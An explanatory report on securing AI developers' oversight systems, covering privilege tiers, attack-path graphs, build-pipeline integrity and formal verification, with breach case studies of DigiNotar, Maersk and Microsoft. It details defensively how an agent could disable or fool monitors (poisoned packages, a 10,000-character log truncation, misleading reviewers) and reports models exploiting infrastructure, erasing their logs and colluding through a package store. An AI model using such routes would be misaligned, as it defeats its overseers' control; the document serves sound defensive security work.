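Control of an oversight system has to include the ability to stop it. SpecterOps' *Getting Started with BHE — Part 2* (2025) defines control as a relationship that can help compromise an asset "or impact its operability". An agent can stop logging by filling the disk where logs are stored, without altering a record or stealing a password. Agents' jobs can also stop a monitor by using up memory or network capacity that it shares with them.

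The arrows also have to show what the systems actually allow, which may be more than anyone approved. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. The written policy records both limits, but the system issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang require that the policy permit every effect that the credentials and checks allow. A developer who draws the graph from policy documents would leave out the arrows that violate this requirement.

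Permissions that change are harder to analyze. In the 1970s, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied whether someone could acquire a given right through a series of permitted changes. According to *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026), they found that this is generally difficult to decide unless the system restricts how rights can change. The graph avoids most of this difficulty by including an arrow for any permission an account could grant itself, as though the account already had it. This produces some false alarms, and it doesn't cover permissions that a Tier 0 administrator adds later, so the developer has to run the test again after each change.

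### Cutting one path is not enough

Suppose an agent's token lets it publish packages to a shared package store. Worker machines on the cluster install software from the store when a job starts. One worker's account can read the whole secrets store, which holds the monitor's deployment key, and whoever has the key can replace the monitor's software. Reading something doesn't usually give control over it, but reading a key does, because the reader can then impersonate its owner. The path is:

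agent → package store → worker machine → deployment key → monitor

Nobody meant to give the agent this power, as with the token that a maintenance program left behind, but the agent is still in Tier 0. It could publish a package containing code that copies the key, wait for the worker to install it, and deploy a monitor that never raises an alert.

The security team finds the path and limits the worker to its own jobs' secrets, which removes the third arrow. But the agent can also edit the instructions that tell the build system how to make software images, and the monitor runs from one of those images. Unless a reviewer catches the edit, a second path remains:

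agent → code repository → build system → monitor

The agent is still in Tier 0 after the team's repair. By Menger's theorem in graph theory, the smallest number of cuts that would change the test result equals the largest number of paths that have no arrow in common, which here is two.

Two cuts are enough only if the team makes them in the right places. Build servers also install packages, so there is an arrow from the package store to the build system. If the team limits the worker's secrets and stops the agent's edits from reaching the build system, the agent can still publish a poisoned package that the build system installs while making the monitor's image. Taking away the agent's rights to publish packages and edit code would block its path to the monitor, but the agent could no longer do its job. The package store would also stay in Tier 0, so anyone else who can publish there would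 still have a path to the monitor.

Cutting the path at the monitor's end works better. The team gives the monitor its own build system and moves the monitor's deployment key to a secrets store that no research machine can read. The package store, the worker and the ordinary build system then no longer belong in Tier 0, and the agent can keep its access to them. The new build system has to take its packages from a separate store that holds only checked copies. Otherwise, the agent could again reach the monitor through the original package store.

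Real networks have far more paths than this. Robbins (2023), in *How to Define Tier-Zero Assets in Active Directory Security*, estimates that the average company's Active Directory has thousands or tens of thousands of attack paths. Robbins works for SpecterOps, BloodHound's vendor, but even if the number were much lower, removing the paths one at a time would be hopeless. Moving a few dependencies close to the oversight systems can remove many paths at once.

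Arrows can come from software flaws as well as permissions. A flaw in the package store's software might let an agent that can only download packages take over the whole store, and nobody can draw an arrow for a flaw nobody has found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure in July 2026. A cautious team can allow for unknown flaws by adding an arrow from the agent to every shared service it can contact, then running the test again. If the agent is in Tier 0 only when those arrows are present, the team knows which services' software its monitors depend on.

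### What a monitor is allowed to read

Biba, one of the two older schemes behind Microsoft's tiers, gives every program and piece of data an integrity level that represents how far people can trust it. Young's *Modeling Integrity* sets out the two main rules of strict integrity, the version most people mean by "the Biba model". A program may read only data at its own level or higher, and may write only to data at its own level or lower. Since no single step can carry information upward, no chain of steps can either.

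A monitor can't follow these rules, because it belongs at the highest level and must read what agents write at the lowest. Biba proposed two other policies in 1977, and both let a program read anything. Under the low-water mark policy, a program's level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. After reading one transcript, a monitor would drop to the agent's level and could no longer send an alert to a Tier 0 system. The ring policy keeps levels fixed and forbids only writing upward. It suits a monitor, but it gives up the guarantee about chains, because a program that has read bad data may then write bad data at its own level. The ring policy relies on programs "to process inputs correctly", as lecture slides from Purdue University put it.

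A monitor built on a language model doesn't warrant that trust, because text in a transcript may lead it to classify a harmful action as acceptable. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a check makes the right decision 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy. Using the monitor therefore requires a risky exception to strict integrity.

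The developer can limit the harm from a fooled monitor by withholding tools, passwords and the right to grant access, none of which a monitor needs. If the monitor can only block actions that the agent's permissions already allow, fooling it will let some bad actions through but won't give the agent any new power. Restricting the monitor to short answers doesn't provide this protection. Zhou and Zhang describe a source that may reply only "yes" or "no" when a program checks whether a draft is approved for release outside the organization. The reply carries very little information, but it can determine whether confidential data gets out.

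Strict integrity would also forbid an agent in Tier 2 from writing to a log in Tier 0, but the scaffold can write the log instead. It records each request before carrying it out and each result as it arrives, then sends the records to storage over a one-way connection, which can't carry commands back. The storage is append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. If each entry also includes a sequence number and a hash of the previous entry, a reader can detect gaps and alterations.

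One-way flow is an old idea in other industries. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives the example of telephone companies, which want their billing system to observe the switching system without affecting it. Information there flows from a system that needs more protection to one that needs less, as Biba's rules allow. An agent's log flows the other way, so the one-way connection protects the agent's side from the log's readers, but the monitor still has to handle hostile text.

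OpenAI's July evaluations suggest that logs are worth protecting. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated. One method was to abuse context compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of a long transcript. If the log keeps only the current transcript, a model that influences the summary can edit its own record. A log that saves each action as it happens doesn't have this weakness.

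An append-only log can still be incomplete. When an agent asks to run a script, the scaffold records the request and the output, but it may have no record of what the script did in between. Sensors on the execution server can capture some of this activity, and OpenAI is adding more of them. But the agent may take over that server, and the sensors' reports are reliable only until it does.

### When two safeguards share a dependency

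A developer wants an agent to have to defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose a permission check and a monitor each fail to stop a harmful action 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that both depend on the same identity service, which fails 0.5% of the time and defeats both when it does. The chance that nothing stops the action is the chance that the service fails, plus the chance that it works but both safeguards fail anyway:

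0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001) = 0.0050995, or about 0.51%.

The shared service has made a joint failure about 51 times as likely, although it is more reliable than either safeguard. Improving the safeguards barely helps:

| Arrangement | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent safeguards | 0.01% |
| The same two with a shared dependency | 0.51% |
| Shared dependency, each safeguard's own failure rate halved | 0.502% |
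| Shared dependency, a third 1% safeguard that also relies on it | 0.500% |
| Shared dependency, its failure rate halved | 0.26% |

The percentages are invented, and failure rates poorly describe an opponent who chooses when to attack. An agent that can retry also improves its odds. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, the agent would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of getting past two independent safeguards, but only about 136 with the shared dependency. That assumption fits a monitor that misjudges one phrasing in a hundred better than it fits a broken identity service, which stays broken until somebody repairs it. Whatever the true percentages, once safeguards share a weak point, fixing it is a better use of money than adding a third safeguard.

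The graph can help the developer find dependencies that safeguards share. The developer lists everything found by searching backward from each safeguard, then looks for points that appear on more than one list. These would include an account that administers both the monitor and the sandbox, or a build system that makes images for both. Other shared dependencies don't appear as arrows in the graph. For example, if the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model, they may have the same blind spots, and an argument that convinces one may convince the other.

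Since the incident, OpenAI has called for overlapping, independent controls. Its high-risk jobs now have two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. It is also restricting or replacing the supporting services that these jobs can contact, so that none offers a less protected way around the isolation. In addition, it is adding controls meant to stop a compromised job from changing its own network boundaries. OpenAI hasn't published the details needed to judge whether the two layers are independent, such as who administers each and what software both rely on.

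### Agents that approve access, and permissions that add up

A developer may let one agent review other agents' requests for access. That agent might have no sensitive access itself, so an ordinary check of its permissions would find no problem. Parisel calls this gatekeeping. In the graph, anyone who can approve access to a system alone has an arrow to it, because they could approve a request from an account they control. An agent that can approve access to the monitor's secrets store is therefore in Tier 0, even if it has never opened the store.

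An agent requesting access can also influence the agent that reviews the request. Suppose a repair agent asks for administrator rights and explains why. It doesn't control the reviewer in the strict sense, but it writes the explanation that the reviewer will base its decision on. Parisel draws a second, looser graph to catch such cases. This graph can include an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The method then flags any pair in which one agent can authorize the other's access and either can influence the other, directly or through a chain. It also flags chains that connect areas that must be kept apart under company policy. Parisel warns that dividing the company into separate areas isn't enough by itself, since influence can pass through agents in between.

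A graph of everything that agents read would connect almost all of them, so Parisel keeps only the arrows between agents whose access spans distant parts of the company. The company is a tree, with divisions that branch into departments and then into individual systems. The distance between two systems is

*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both, and *F* is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, a sensitive finance system and a sensitive engineering system are about 0.22 apart, while two systems within one finance team are about 0.014 apart. The example drops every arrow below the first figure.

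At an AI developer, this method could discard the arrow that a security team most needs to see, the one from the agents' sandboxes to the monitors. If both are in the research infrastructure department, the distance between them may be too small for the method to keep the arrow. The developer would have to put oversight systems in their own branch near the top of the tree, or keep every arrow that leads to them regardless of distance.

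Requiring a second approval helps only if the system blocks the action until both approvals are given. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, distinguishes "all-of" rules, under which every relevant party must agree, from "any-of" rules, under which one is enough. It warns that a system that silently falls back on any-of will carry out actions that lack full authority. A second agent's approval may also add little if both agents run the same model and read the same misleading explanation.

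An agent may also use its authority to do something for a requester who isn't allowed to do it, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. For example, a coding agent with no rights over the cluster might ask a repair agent to restart a service, and the repair agent might do it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by limiting the request to permissions that everyone in the chain of requests has. The repair agent could then restart the service on its own initiative but not on the coding agent's behalf.

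Separate permissions can also combine to allow something that nobody approved. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent in charge passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. In the same way, if a developer runs two monitoring servers and lets each of two repair agents take one offline for maintenance, the agents could together shut down all monitoring. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the overall limit before acting. Checking the limit and reserving part of it must happen in a single step, or both agents could claim the same remaining share.

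A graph of single arrows can't represent this, because neither agent can stop the monitoring alone. In a revised test, the developer pools everything that all the agents hold, adds whatever any combination of those things would control, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the pool ever includes the power to stop or alter an oversight system, the design fails. Pooling assumes that the agents would cooperate, even if they work on unrelated tasks. This is reasonable for agents that can write to a place that others read, since OpenAI found agents from separate evaluation runs using its package store as a message board.

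An agent can also combine pieces of information, and the graph helps much less with this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent with authorized access to records, tickets, messages and code changes may infer things that none of them reveals alone. A research agent that can read the staff calendar, the alert settings and the cluster's maintenance schedule could work out when a muted alert would go unnoticed the longest. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that a system should be able to limit which combinations of resources one agent may use. Someone would first have to identify the dangerous combinations, and could easily overlook one that includes a calendar.

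## Agent-written code that runs in higher tiers

An agent with no account on the monitor's servers can still change how the monitor behaves if it writes code that people later install there. Suppose a research agent is asked to speed up a log-reading library that the monitor and other programs share. The agent does this by cutting every tool output to its first 10,000 characters. Once the monitor's team installs the new version, any agent can hide an action from the monitor by printing 10,000 harmless characters first.

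The research agent never signed in to Tier 0, and it may have meant no harm, since most programs don't need the end of a very long output. Separating accounts doesn't prevent this, because the people who updated the monitor were authorized to do so. The number of such routes into higher tiers depends on how much of a developer's infrastructure its agents write.

### Agents that use infrastructure and agents that build it

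In Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes between users and developers of infrastructure. Agents that only use a cluster have roughly the permissions of a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. They submit jobs to a scheduler, and the infrastructure isolates those jobs from everything else. Agents that develop the cluster rewrite the scheduler, the operating system, the routers and the software that connects the chips, so their code may be part of the sandbox that users' code runs in.

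Shlegeris imagines a company with 200,000 AI programmers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and asks what would push it to let them build infrastructure. The company will want to let them if they can make security-critical code run much faster. Shlegeris guesses that most gains in training lie elsewhere, for example in better model architectures, but some may come from low-level network settings that do matter for security. New hardware is another reason, because manufacturers are still developing networking equipment for AI and design some of it for customers to program, so somebody has to write that code. Even security concerns could lead the company to use agents, because it might rewrite all of its off-the-shelf software in a hurry if it suspects flaws or backdoors.

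Saving computing power can also weaken the separation between agents, even without new infrastructure code. Researchers currently use extra computing power to save their own time, for example by rebuilding containers so that their software doesn't conflict. A company with plentiful agents and scarce chips might instead put many agents on one server, perhaps under a single account, which would make it much harder to track what information passed between them. On the other hand, agents may be able to work under detailed permission rules that people would find too tedious, which would help security.

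Shlegeris remains unsure how strong these pressures will be, and found that infrastructure engineers at AI companies mostly hadn't thought the question through. Restricting agents to the role of users wouldn't make them safe, since they could still poison training data or run unauthorized copies of a model. OpenAI's staff already use agents to troubleshoot research infrastructure and write code for it, so the practical problem is how to accept that code without letting agents decide what runs in Tier 0.

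### From a proposed change to a running monitor

The change to the log library passes through several systems before it reaches the monitor, and someone could alter the code at each step.

| Step | What happens | Who or what could alter the code |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent uploads its edit with tests and an explanation | Anyone who can write to the same draft, or who publishes a package that the edit adds |
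| Review | A person reads the edit and approves it | The agent, if it can add to the edit after approval; a repository administrator who can skip review |
| Build | A server gathers the source code and packages, and a compiler turns them into a program | Whoever controls the server, the compiler, the packages or the build instructions |
| Signing | A service uses a signing key to attach a digital signature to the finished program | Whoever holds the key, or can get the service to sign a different file |
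| Deployment | A tool checks the signature and installs the program on the monitor's servers | Whoever controls the tool, and so can skip the check or install an older signed version with a known flaw |

Only the reviewer considers whether the change is a good idea. The later steps are supposed to preserve what the reviewer approved. A signature, for example, proves that someone with the key approved this exact file, but not what happened to the code beforehand.

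The reviewer also sees little, in this case only a 10,000-character limit, a passing test and a note about speed. None of the edited lines mentions the monitor.

### The SolarWinds build server

Intruders used the build step to plant a backdoor in Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. They first entered the company's network on September 4, 2019, according to The Hacker News (2021). Krebs on Security (2021) reports that an October update carried their test code to customers and they were inserting the real backdoor by February 2020.

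CrowdStrike's investigation report, *SUNSPOT*, explains why SolarWinds' programmers didn't notice the tampering. The intruders had put a program on a build server. When an Orion build started, the program replaced one source file just before the compiler read it, then restored the original when the build ended. The intruders also took care to avoid build errors and warnings, which would have led programmers to investigate. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update. SecurityWeek reported that the intruders appear to have sent further malware only to the few hundred customers that interested them.

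Anyone who read the code in the repository would have found it clean. The signature was genuine, so customers who checked it had no reason to reject the update. The build server therefore controlled Orion on every customer's network, regardless of how SolarWinds classified the server internally. This is why a build system belongs in the highest tier that runs the code it builds.

The SolarWinds attack shows that an intruder can get from a build server into the systems it supplies, and that every later check can miss them. But it is a single case involving skilled human intruders and a commercial product, so we can't infer from it how often build servers are compromised or whether an agent could carry out the same attack.

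### What the common safeguards guarantee

Code ownership is a repository rule that nobody can change certain files without approval from a named team. It guarantees that the monitor's team approves every change to the monitor's own files, but it doesn't cover code that the monitor imports, such as the log library, unless the team owns that too. The team also has to own the file that lists the owners, or someone could remove the team from it.

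Multi-party authorization requires approval from more than one person for a sensitive action, such as merging code into the monitor or using its signing key. Someone who steals one employee's account then can't do either alone. But the system only counts accounts, so an agent that can use two employees' accounts could supply both approvals. A researcher who asked an agent for a change is in effect its author, so a careful rule would require approvals from other people.

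An isolated build runs in a fresh environment with no internet access and only the inputs on a fixed list. The system destroys the environment afterward, so one build can't leave anything behind to corrupt the next. At SolarWinds, the intruders' program stayed on the build server and restarted whenever the machine did, which a disposable environment would have prevented. Isolation doesn't stop someone who controls the system that creates these environments, and it doesn't keep out a harmful package that is on the list.

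A reproducible build always produces the same file, bit for bit, from the same inputs. Achieving this takes work, because builds often record the time or process files in a varying order. A second, separately administered server can then repeat the build and compare the results. At SolarWinds, this comparison would have exposed the altered program, unless the intruders had also reached the second server. It would not expose the 10,000-character limit, because both servers would build the limit into the library.

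With signed provenance, the build system signs a record of the source version, tools and instructions behind each file. The deployment tool can refuse any file without such a record, so nobody can install a program from a laptop or from an unreviewed version of the code. The record is only as reliable as the system that makes it. If the compromised SolarWinds server had produced one, it would have listed the clean source code.

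### Why clean source code is not enough

All of these safeguards rely on a compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how a compiler can insert a backdoor that doesn't appear in any source code. This is possible because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the old version to build the new one.

Thompson began with a harmless example. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source code and builds a new compiler. The source code can then use the symbol alone, because the new compiler already contains the number. Every later compiled version also contains the number, though it no longer appears in the source.

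A backdoor can survive the same way. Thompson planted code in a compiler that recognized the Unix operating system's login program and made it accept a secret password. Anybody who read the compiler's source would have spotted this code, so he added a second piece that recognized the compiler itself and inserted both pieces into each new version. After one build, a programmer can delete both pieces from the source. Every new compiler will still contain them, even though the source code of the compiler and the login program is clean. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code, and added that the trick gets harder to detect at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor.

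Reproducible builds don't catch this if both servers use the same compiler, because both will produce identical copies of the bad program. David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation describes a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. A tester builds the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the second build with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. If the two match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source doesn't, unless the unrelated compiler has the same trap.

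An agent that maintains the compiler for Tier 0 software is therefore writing Tier 0 code, even if its job is only to make programs run faster.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

If a reviewer approves a change whose flaw is visible in the code, like the limit on tool outputs, no safeguard that only preserves the approved code will stop it. A critic could object that people can't read code as fast as agents write it. Agents at OpenAI already run for more hours than its researchers work. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may also stop reading closely.

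No published figures show how well code review keeps up with agent-written code inside AI developers, but efforts to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software give some idea of the problem. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and disclose 5,087 such vulnerabilities, and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Checking the findings is also slow. In a separate count, Anthropic reported that people had carefully assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 vulnerabilities that its model Mythos Preview rated as high or critical.

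The comparison with open-source maintainers is loose. Writing a patch takes longer than reading one, and many maintainers are volunteers, while an AI developer can hire reviewers. The developer can also leave a change unmerged until someone reads it, whereas a vulnerability is already in the code. The danger for the developer is that impatient colleagues will want the change merged unread.

The best answer to the objection that humans can't review all agent-written code is to reduce how much needs careful reading. As a made-up example, suppose agents propose 5,000 changes a day and a reviewer can study 10. Reading everything would take 500 reviewers. If one change in 500 affects Tier 0, the company needs only one reviewer for those changes, or two if each change needs two approvals. But if agents are rewriting the infrastructure and one change in 20 affects Tier 0, it needs 25 reviewers,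 or 50 with double approval. The objection is therefore much stronger against a developer whose agents build its most trusted systems.

Changing Tier 0 slowly also helps. The monitor's team can keep its own checked copy of the log library and update it once a month, so the new limit doesn't take effect until someone has asked what changed and why the monitor needs it. This delays useful fixes too. Some security flaws need a fix within hours, so the team also needs a faster route, and an attacker has an incentive to describe a harmful change as urgent to get it through that route.

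AI reviewers would probably catch many mistakes that a tired person would miss. But a model that can approve changes to the monitor on its own is in Tier 0, like an agent that approves access requests, and the agent that wrote the code could mislead it in the same way.

### Proving that code has the right properties

Formal verification is a way to trust code that nobody has read closely. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

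Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic turned the expected results of those tests into precise statements about the compiled programs, and Claude wrote proofs of those statements for the proof checker Rocq.

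EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proof work took a few weeks. For each of the 239 test programs, the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks on every input under 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test can only try some inputs. Claude wrote about a billion lines of proof, according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). No team of people could review that much, but they don't need to because a proof checker can verify it.

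The project also partly solves Thompson's problem, because its proofs cover compiled programs instead of source code. If a compiler had inserted a backdoor that broke one of the proved properties, the proof would have failed. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for working on compiled programs, that nobody then has to assume the compiler is free of bugs. The deployment tool still has to install the exact file that the proof covers, and people still have to trust the proof checker, the mathematical model of the processor and the processor itself.

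The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a simulated machine with a RISC-V processor, a type much less common than the x86 chips that Leip's project covers. A real scheduler does many things at once and exchanges messages with thousands of machines. A program can also be proved not to crash and still fail to do its job. For example, a log library that discards everything after 10,000 characters could pass with no errors.

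Google DeepMind has proved properties closer to what a monitor needs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved security guarantees for compiled code from the messaging service Signal, including that users can authenticate each other. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, such as the specification and the model of the processor. The proofs cover one-to-one sessions and messaging in a small test program, not the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

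Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a firm that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. An experiment gives this some support. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used another team's published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with its own proof checker. On one set of simple tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no formal guarantee about their results, so the checker had mostly confirmed things like whether they would finish running. Only 1.9% included a guarantee that referred to a rule in a separate specification.

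The 1.9% figure exaggerates the problem. The method's sample prompt contained no such promises, so the model was less likely to write them, and a promise can be meaningful without referring to a separate rule. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires a reference to a separate rule. On two other sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak rules are one possible cause. For example, a program that should find the largest number in a list can satisfy the rule "the answer is at least 0" by always answering 0.

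For the log library, the right property to prove would be that the monitor receives every character the agent's tools returned. The 10,000-character limit violates that property, so no valid proof could exist and the checker would reject the change, however convincing the agent's explanation. Permission checks, log storage and shutdown controls are also good candidates for proof, because each is fairly small and people can say exactly what it should do. The monitor's verdicts are not good candidates, because nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough to prove that a language model will recognize it.

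An agent whose change fails might propose a different specification that guarantees only the first 10,000 characters. Specifications for Tier 0 software therefore belong in Tier 0 too, and people have to read every change to them.

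## Post-mortems of compromised company networks

Investigations of break-ins show whether intruders follow chains of control in practice, and where the boundaries between systems failed. Four well-known cases are the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar in 2011, the shipping company Maersk in 2017, and Microsoft in 2023 and again in an intrusion it disclosed in January 2024. The useful questions about each are which less trusted system could control a more trusted one, whether logs and backups survived outside the attacker's reach, and which tier rule would have blocked the attacker's path.

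### One password for every certificate server

DigiNotar was a certificate authority that browsers worldwide trusted to confirm websites' identities, so anyone who controlled its certificate servers could impersonate almost any site.

Staff needed door cards, a PIN and a hand scan to enter the room that held the certificate servers. The network had 24 segments, and these servers were in one called Secure-net, which had no direct connection from the internet. *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that this layout followed best practice. But the company didn't strictly enforce the separation between segments, and many of the firewall's 156 rules were exceptions that let traffic pass between them.

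The intruder got in on June 17, 2011, through public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. One of them held a file with the password for a database in the office network, and the firewall let that server connect to the database. The intruder took over the database's machine and had reached Secure-net by July 1, but Fox-IT never established how. The earliest suspicious traffic there came from a workstation that the investigators did not have time to examine.

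All the certificate servers in Secure-net belonged to a single Windows domain, and the intruder was using the domain's administrator rights before the end of July 1. Prins (2011) noted in the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, that one username and password gave access to every certificate server, and that an attacker could easily crack the password. On one of these servers, investigators found deleted files of password hashes from three others. The intruder eventually compromised all eight certificate servers.

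The shared domain explains how the intruder spread from one certificate server to the rest, but not how they entered Secure-net. Tiering mainly aims to prevent that entry. Its rules would have barred anything in the office network from controlling a machine in Secure-net or holding a credential that worked there. Fox-IT found an administrator's cached password hash in a file on one of the public web servers. If that password also worked in Secure-net, a ban on using it elsewhere might have kept the intruder out, but the evidence is inconclusive. Stopping the spread inside Secure-net would have required separate credentials for each server, much as LAPS gives each workstation its own local password.

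DigiNotar also had two safeguards that should have worked even after an intruder reached the servers. Two people had to approve each certificate request, but they did so in a separate application, and the certificate server automatically signed any request it received, so an intruder on the server could skip the approval. The signing keys were in a protected device that kept each key inactive until an employee inserted a smartcard and entered a PIN. But six of the eight servers regularly signed lists of revoked certificates without anyone present, which is possible only if the keys are already active. Once an employee had activated a key, anyone who controlled the server could use it.

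One smartcard, for certificates used in shop payments, reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. The intruder had also taken over the server for these certificates, but could not use its keys without the card. These were the only certificates that Fox-IT could exclude from suspicion.

The certificate servers kept their own logs, and the intruder had full administrator rights on those machines. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could therefore use suspicious entries as clues, but could not take a clean log as evidence that nothing had happened. They found that someone had deleted or altered database records. The serial number of a false certificate for Google's websites survived only in a deleted file that they recovered. The firewall's logs survived on a separate management server, with almost 113 million entries for June and July. Fox-IT used them to date the intruder's movements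 between network segments.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19, 32 days after it began, when staff repaired an automated test that had stopped working. The test compared the certificates the servers had issued with the company's office records and found some that nobody had ordered. The company revoked the ones it found and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed the Google certificate. In August, someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, until a Gmail user posted a browser warning on a support forum.

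Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. Backups did not help, because the intruder could have made certificates that looked identical to real ones, and nobody could prove which were genuine. The Dutch government and the browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and a court declared it bankrupt on September 20.

### How Maersk lost 150 copies of its directory

On June 27, 2017, the destructive program NotPetya spread through updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting package that most companies doing business in Ukraine used. Attackers had seized the update mechanism, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, so customers installed the malware themselves, as SolarWinds customers did with Orion. At Maersk, the infection started with one user in the Odessa office. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated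 Several Unnamed US Firms* quotes the company's security chief, Andy Powell, as saying that most of the damage was done in seven minutes. Zeus News gives an hour, but either was too fast for any monitoring team to do much.

NotPetya could spread by copying credentials from an infected computer's memory, as in pass-the-hash, or by exploiting flaws in Windows file sharing. An infection that began on an office computer destroyed nearly all of Maersk's domain controllers. If NotPetya reached them with an administrator's credentials, the ban on using such accounts on ordinary machines would have stopped it. If it exploited the flaws, sign-in rules would not have helped, and Maersk would have needed patches or network barriers. Barriers around a domain controller can never be complete, because ordinary computers have to contact it to check passwords. Columbia University's *NotPetya* (2022), a case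 study of the attack, emphasizes dividing the network and planning for data recovery.

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which copied their data to one another so that any of them could replace the others. Bekker (2018) explains that this plan overlooked the possibility of losing them all at once. It would have worked well against a fire in a data center, but NotPetya could destroy any domain controller it reached, so the 150 copies offered little more protection than one. According to Powell, NotPetya's designers also built it to destroy online backups, and Maersk thought it had nothing left to restart the network from.

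Maersk's administrators called data centers around the world until they found one intact domain controller, in Ghana. A power cut had knocked it offline before the attack, so it served as an accidental offline backup. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cautions that this story comes from journalism, not an official forensic report. But on the podcast The Ransomware Files, two people who used to run identity management at Maersk also describe rescuing the only surviving copy of the directory.

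Maersk took nine days to restore its directory, and Powell thought the target should be 24 hours. Maersk's chair said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. The ships stayed under control, but bookings and port gates failed. Maersk estimated the financial effect at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk's mainframes, Linux machines and storage network escaped infection, so it could recover from backups, according to former executive Adam Banks in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). This fits with Powell's account if Banks meant business data and not the directory. Maersk still had to restore the directory first because, as one IT staff member put it in Bekker's account, without the domain controllers "we can't recover anything".

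### A consumer key that opened government mail

In May and June 2023, intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 related individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, attributes the attack to a group with ties to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558.

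When someone signs in to Microsoft's cloud, an identity service gives them a token signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox named in the token. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore write a token for any user and skip both the password and the second factor. The intruders, Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, though nobody has established how they got it.

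That key should have worked only for personal accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft ran a consumer identity system designed more than 20 years earlier and a newer one for companies and governments. At customers' request, it built a single service that listed the current signing keys of both systems. But it didn't adequately update the software that its own and its partners' applications used to tell the two sets of keys apart. The enterprise mail service checked that a token had a valid Microsoft signature, but not that the signing key was authorized for enterprise accounts. With the stolen key, the intruders could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, anywhere in the world.

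The key should also have expired. Microsoft replaced its enterprise keys automatically but its consumer keys by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after the manual process contributed to a major outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that replacing the key on schedule would have made it useless by 2023, and that without the mix-up between the two systems no government department or company would have been affected.

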